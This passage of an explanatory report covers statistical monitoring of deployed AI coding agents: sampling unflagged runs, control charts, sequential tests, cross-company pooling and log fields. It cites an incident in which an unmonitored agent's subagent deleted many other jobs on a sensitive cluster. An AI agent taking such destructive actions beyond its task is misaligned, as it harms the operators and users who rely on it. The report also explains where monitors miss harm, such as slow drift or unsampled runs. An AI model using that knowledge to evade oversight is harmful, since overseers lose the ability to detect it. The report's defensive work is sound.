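OpenAI samples unflagged traffic because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Reviewers can also use this sample to compare contexts. Suppose two contexts each have 100 harmful runs, and the probes flag 80 in the first but only 40 in the second, where the harm is less familiar. Reviewing only flagged runs would make the first context look twice as bad. A random 5% of the unflagged runs would include, on average, 1 of the 20 missed cases in the first context and 3 of the 60 in the second. Weighting each of these cases by 20 and adding the flagged cases gives an average estimate of 100 harmful runs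 in both contexts.

Those corrected figures are averages, and an estimate from a single sample is much less reliable. The correction depends on finding only one run in the first context and three in the second, so the standard errors are about 19 and 34 cases. The developer could reduce both by reviewing more unflagged traffic. The correction also assumes that the later layers recognise what the probes missed. If the reviewing model misses the same cases, random sampling alone won't reveal them, so people need to read some of the sample too.

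When each run has a very small chance of review, estimates of the number of harmful runs have larger errors. If reviewers check 0.2% of a million runs, they see 2,000. Finding one harmful run would give an estimate of 500 in total. If they found none, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 1,500 harmful runs.

Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of review. In one example from Anthropic's report, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. One of the agent's subagents deleted many other jobs, and the company found out only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Unlogged runs leave no cases to weight, so an estimate from reviewed traffic describes only the traffic that Anthropic could have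 reviewed.

The unit of sampling also changes the weights. If a company samples single requests at 0.2%, the chance that it samples at least one request from a run of n requests is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is about 2% for 10 requests and 86% for 1,000. If each request includes the earlier steps, as is common in agent software, reviewers will find harm in long runs much more often than in short ones. The company then has to calculate the chance of finding the harm from all the requests that contain it. Sampling whole runs avoids this.

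Knowing which context to suspect makes sampling far more efficient. In the running example, 3 of the 10,000 runs in C are harmful, compared with 99 of the other 990,000. The table compares two ways to allocate 60,000 reviews.

| | Uniform sample | All of C, random sample elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in C | 600 | 10,000 |
| Harmful runs found in C, on average | 0.18 | 3 |
| Reviews elsewhere | 59,400 | 50,000 |
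| Harmful runs found elsewhere, on average | 5.9 | 5.0 |

A uniform sample would most likely find no cases in C. Sampling by context finds all three there and only about one fewer elsewhere. If the dangerous context turns out to be a different rare one, the chance of reviewing a given run there falls only from 6% to 5%. The developer should sample suspected rare contexts heavily and keep a random sample of everything else. It also has to record the sampling rates whenever they change, because people will change them.

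### Watching for changes over time

A developer may also want to know when a context becomes more dangerous. Suppose the million runs of the running example are one week's traffic, so C has one harmful run a week at the ordinary rate. A control chart plots the weekly count against limits of

μ ± kσ,

where μ is the mean of a reference period, σ is its standard deviation, and k is usually 2 or 3. For a Poisson count with a mean of 1, σ is also 1. With k = 3, the upper limit is 4, so the chart raises an alarm at five or more harmful runs. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can't show that a context has become safer.

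Five or more harmful runs occur by chance in about 0.4% of weeks, so a year of weekly counts has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 63% for k = 2. A developer who watches 100 contexts with k = 3 should expect about 19 false alarms a year. The stricter limit is also slow to detect a real increase. If the rate in C triples, each week has only an 18% chance of setting off an alarm, so the average wait is more than five weeks.

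Collecting the counts over many weeks uses the data better, but testing them repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. A developer might run an ordinary significance test every Monday on all the data so far and stop at the first p-value below 5%. With a normally distributed statistic, the chance of at least one false positive in 52 weekly tests is about 32%, and with enough further tests a false positive becomes almost certain.

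A sequential test allows for this. Let h be the number of harmful runs in C after t weeks. The probability of this count at the tripled rate, divided by its probability at the ordinary rate, is

(3t)ʰ e^(−3t) / [tʰ e^(−t)] = 3ʰ × e^(−2t).

This likelihood ratio is an e-value, like the ones Madras and colleagues used. If the rate is ordinary, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. The developer can therefore check every week, or after every run, and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. With weekly checks, an alarm requires at least five harmful runs in the first week, seven in the first two weeks or nine in the first three. At the tripled rate, an alarm within three weeks is more likely than not.

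The test works well if the rate was already high at the start. But after a year at the ordinary rate, the accumulated evidence against a tripling is so strong that a later tripling would take about nine months to set off the alarm. A cumulative sum chart solves this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but it no longer guarantees a low probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000 and weekly checks, false alarms are at least 1,000 weeks apart on average, and the chart detects a tripled rate in about six weeks. Monitoring 100 contexts with the same total number of false alarms would require a threshold of 100,000, which adds three or four weeks to the detection time.

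These numbers assume that the developer knows the ordinary rate of harmful runs and that those runs are independent. One broken script could cause many harmful runs and set off any of these alarms.

The ordinary rate can also change for harmless reasons. OpenAI notes that changes in users, tasks and settings make it hard to compare models in live use. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested how harmless changes affect a control chart. The researchers simulated five agents based on GPT-4o mini that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. The researchers measured how similar the agents' answers were from one step to the next and reduced the state of the whole group to one number per step.

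With limits fixed from an early period, the chart raised repeated alarms even though the agents were only learning new answers. Adaptive limits, calculated from the previous 200 steps, avoided most of these alarms. Helm and colleagues then made one agent harmful. The adaptive chart detected an abrupt change, but when the change was slow, the limits moved with the behaviour, which mostly stayed within them. In repeated simulations, slower changes set off fewer alarms at all three sensitivity settings. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor has to trade false alarms against missed changes. Their charts had the advantage of using later steps to help calculate each step's number, which a live monitor cannot do.

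This trade-off is most severe for a chart of general behaviour, which should change as agents learn. A fixed limit suits a chart of confirmed harm better. The bank can decide to accept 2 harmful runs in 10,000 on live servers and keep that limit whatever happened in the previous 200 days.

The developer can also compare C with other contexts in the same week. C has 1% of the traffic, so it should have about 1% of the week's harmful runs if its runs are harmful as often as those elsewhere. Switching to a monitor that finds twice as much harm in every context won't change that share. Such differences occur in practice. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The share won't reveal harm that rises in every context at once, so the developer also needs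 the fixed limit.

Whichever chart the developer uses, the count it plots must not be capped by how many cases people can review. Anthropic's pipeline selects about 50 trajectories a week for people to read. If 50 is the most they can handle, misbehaviour could double without any increase in the number of cases they read. The developer could avoid this problem by plotting the number of runs the automatic filter flags, or by weighting each case to account for that week's chance of selection.

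### Who can supply the context

Tool providers and users also know parts of the context, as the developer and the deployer do. A payment company can tell whether a transfer went through or was reversed, and it sees calls from agents run by many companies. The user knows what the task was for and may be the first to notice that the result was wrong.

Suppose 100 companies each have 10,000 runs of the coding agent, 100 of them in C. Even at the tripled rate, each company has a 97% chance of seeing no harm in C. They have the three harmful runs of the running example only when their runs are counted together. They could combine what they know in several ways.

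| Arrangement | What leaves the deployer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context labels | A label with each request, such as "live server" | The developer can sort its own verdicts by context | Labels may reveal business details or mean different things at different companies |
| Local analysis | Results only | The monitor can use confidential traces and databases | One deployer has too few runs, and its monitor may differ from others |
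| Pooled counts | Harmful and total runs in each context | Many small deployers can detect a difference together | Nobody can later sort the counts by a feature that they left out |

Shared labels take the least work once everyone has agreed what they mean. One yes-or-no label reveals little, but 20 of them have about a million combinations, so a rare combination could identify a customer. Deployers should share only the labels that somebody plans to compare.

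Companies that can't share traces can pool counts instead. Adding up raw counts across companies could bring back the problem of customers with different tasks, so each company should be a separate stratum. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio makes this easy because its numerator and denominator are both sums over strata, so each company can calculate its own two terms and send only those. In the example, the numerator terms add up to 2.97 and the denominator terms to 0.99, which gives a ratio of 3.

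A rule that hides small counts would ruin this calculation, because nearly all the companies' counts of harm in C are zero or one. With a cryptographic method called secure aggregation, a coordinator can learn the totals without seeing any company's contribution. This protects the companies better than hiding small counts and loses no information about the total. But the companies all have to use the same definition of harm and monitors with similar error rates, and a coordinator who sees only totals can't check that they do.

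Limits on data retention make all of this harder, but a developer can still measure how often each verdict occurs in each context without storing any conversations. A monitor can read a run while the agent is working, add one to the count for that context and verdict, and then discard the text. The developer then can't check the verdicts later or repeat the analysis with a better monitor.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where keeping raw transcripts mattered. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for contractors who gave feedback on its models. It also switched off the log of flagged traffic, so counts of flagged traffic would have been missing for those eleven months. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate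 tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

Longer storage also helps detect harm that builds up over several requests. In its August report, Anthropic planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it had caught several attacks on customers, made through their own compromised accounts, only by looking across many requests. Objections from business customers ended mandatory storage. Those objections were reasonable too, since a leak of a month of a bank's prompts would be serious.

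A compromise is to keep summaries of all runs for a long time, but keep full traces only for flagged runs and a random sample, and only for a short time. The bank can store those traces itself and let the developer run queries or a monitor on them. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs, but these logs allow comparison across companies only if the companies also agree to share labels or counts.

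### A minimal log for one run

The summary of each run can be short. At 500 bytes each, a million summaries take up half a gigabyte, so storing them costs almost nothing compared with reviewing traces. Harmless and unreviewed runs must have summaries too. The table shows what the bank and its partners might record for one run of the coding agent. No single party needs to hold all of it, as long as they can use the run identifier to join the parts.

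| Field | Example | Who can supply it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A random number | Deployer | Joining the trace to server logs and later complaints |
| Customer or script, as a code | Group 417 | Deployer | Detecting runs that fail together |
| Start time and number of actions | 14:05, 38 actions | Developer or deployer | Charts over time and rates per action |
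| Versions of the model, agent software and monitor | Three version numbers | Developer and deployer | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the monitor |
| Prompt template | Template 12 | Deployer | Comparing instructions without storing their text |
| Tools and permissions | Command line, may delete files | Deployer | Comparing runs with different access |
| Environment | Live server | Deployer | Comparing C with other contexts |
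| Task type and size of codebase at the start | Test repair, 40,000 lines | Deployer or user | Comparing like with like |
| Route to review and chance of review | Random sample, 5% | Whoever runs the monitor | Weighting the found cases |
| Verdicts of the monitor and of any human reviewer | Flagged, confirmed | Monitor's operator and reviewer | Estimating error rates in each context |
| Harmful attempts and whether a safeguard blocked them | One deletion, not blocked | Deployer or tool provider | Counting near misses |
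| Outcome and date of discovery | Data restored two days later | Deployer, tool provider or user | Finding harm that the monitor missed |
| Location of the full trace and deletion date | Bank's archive, 30 days | Whoever stores the trace | Checking verdicts and replaying the run |
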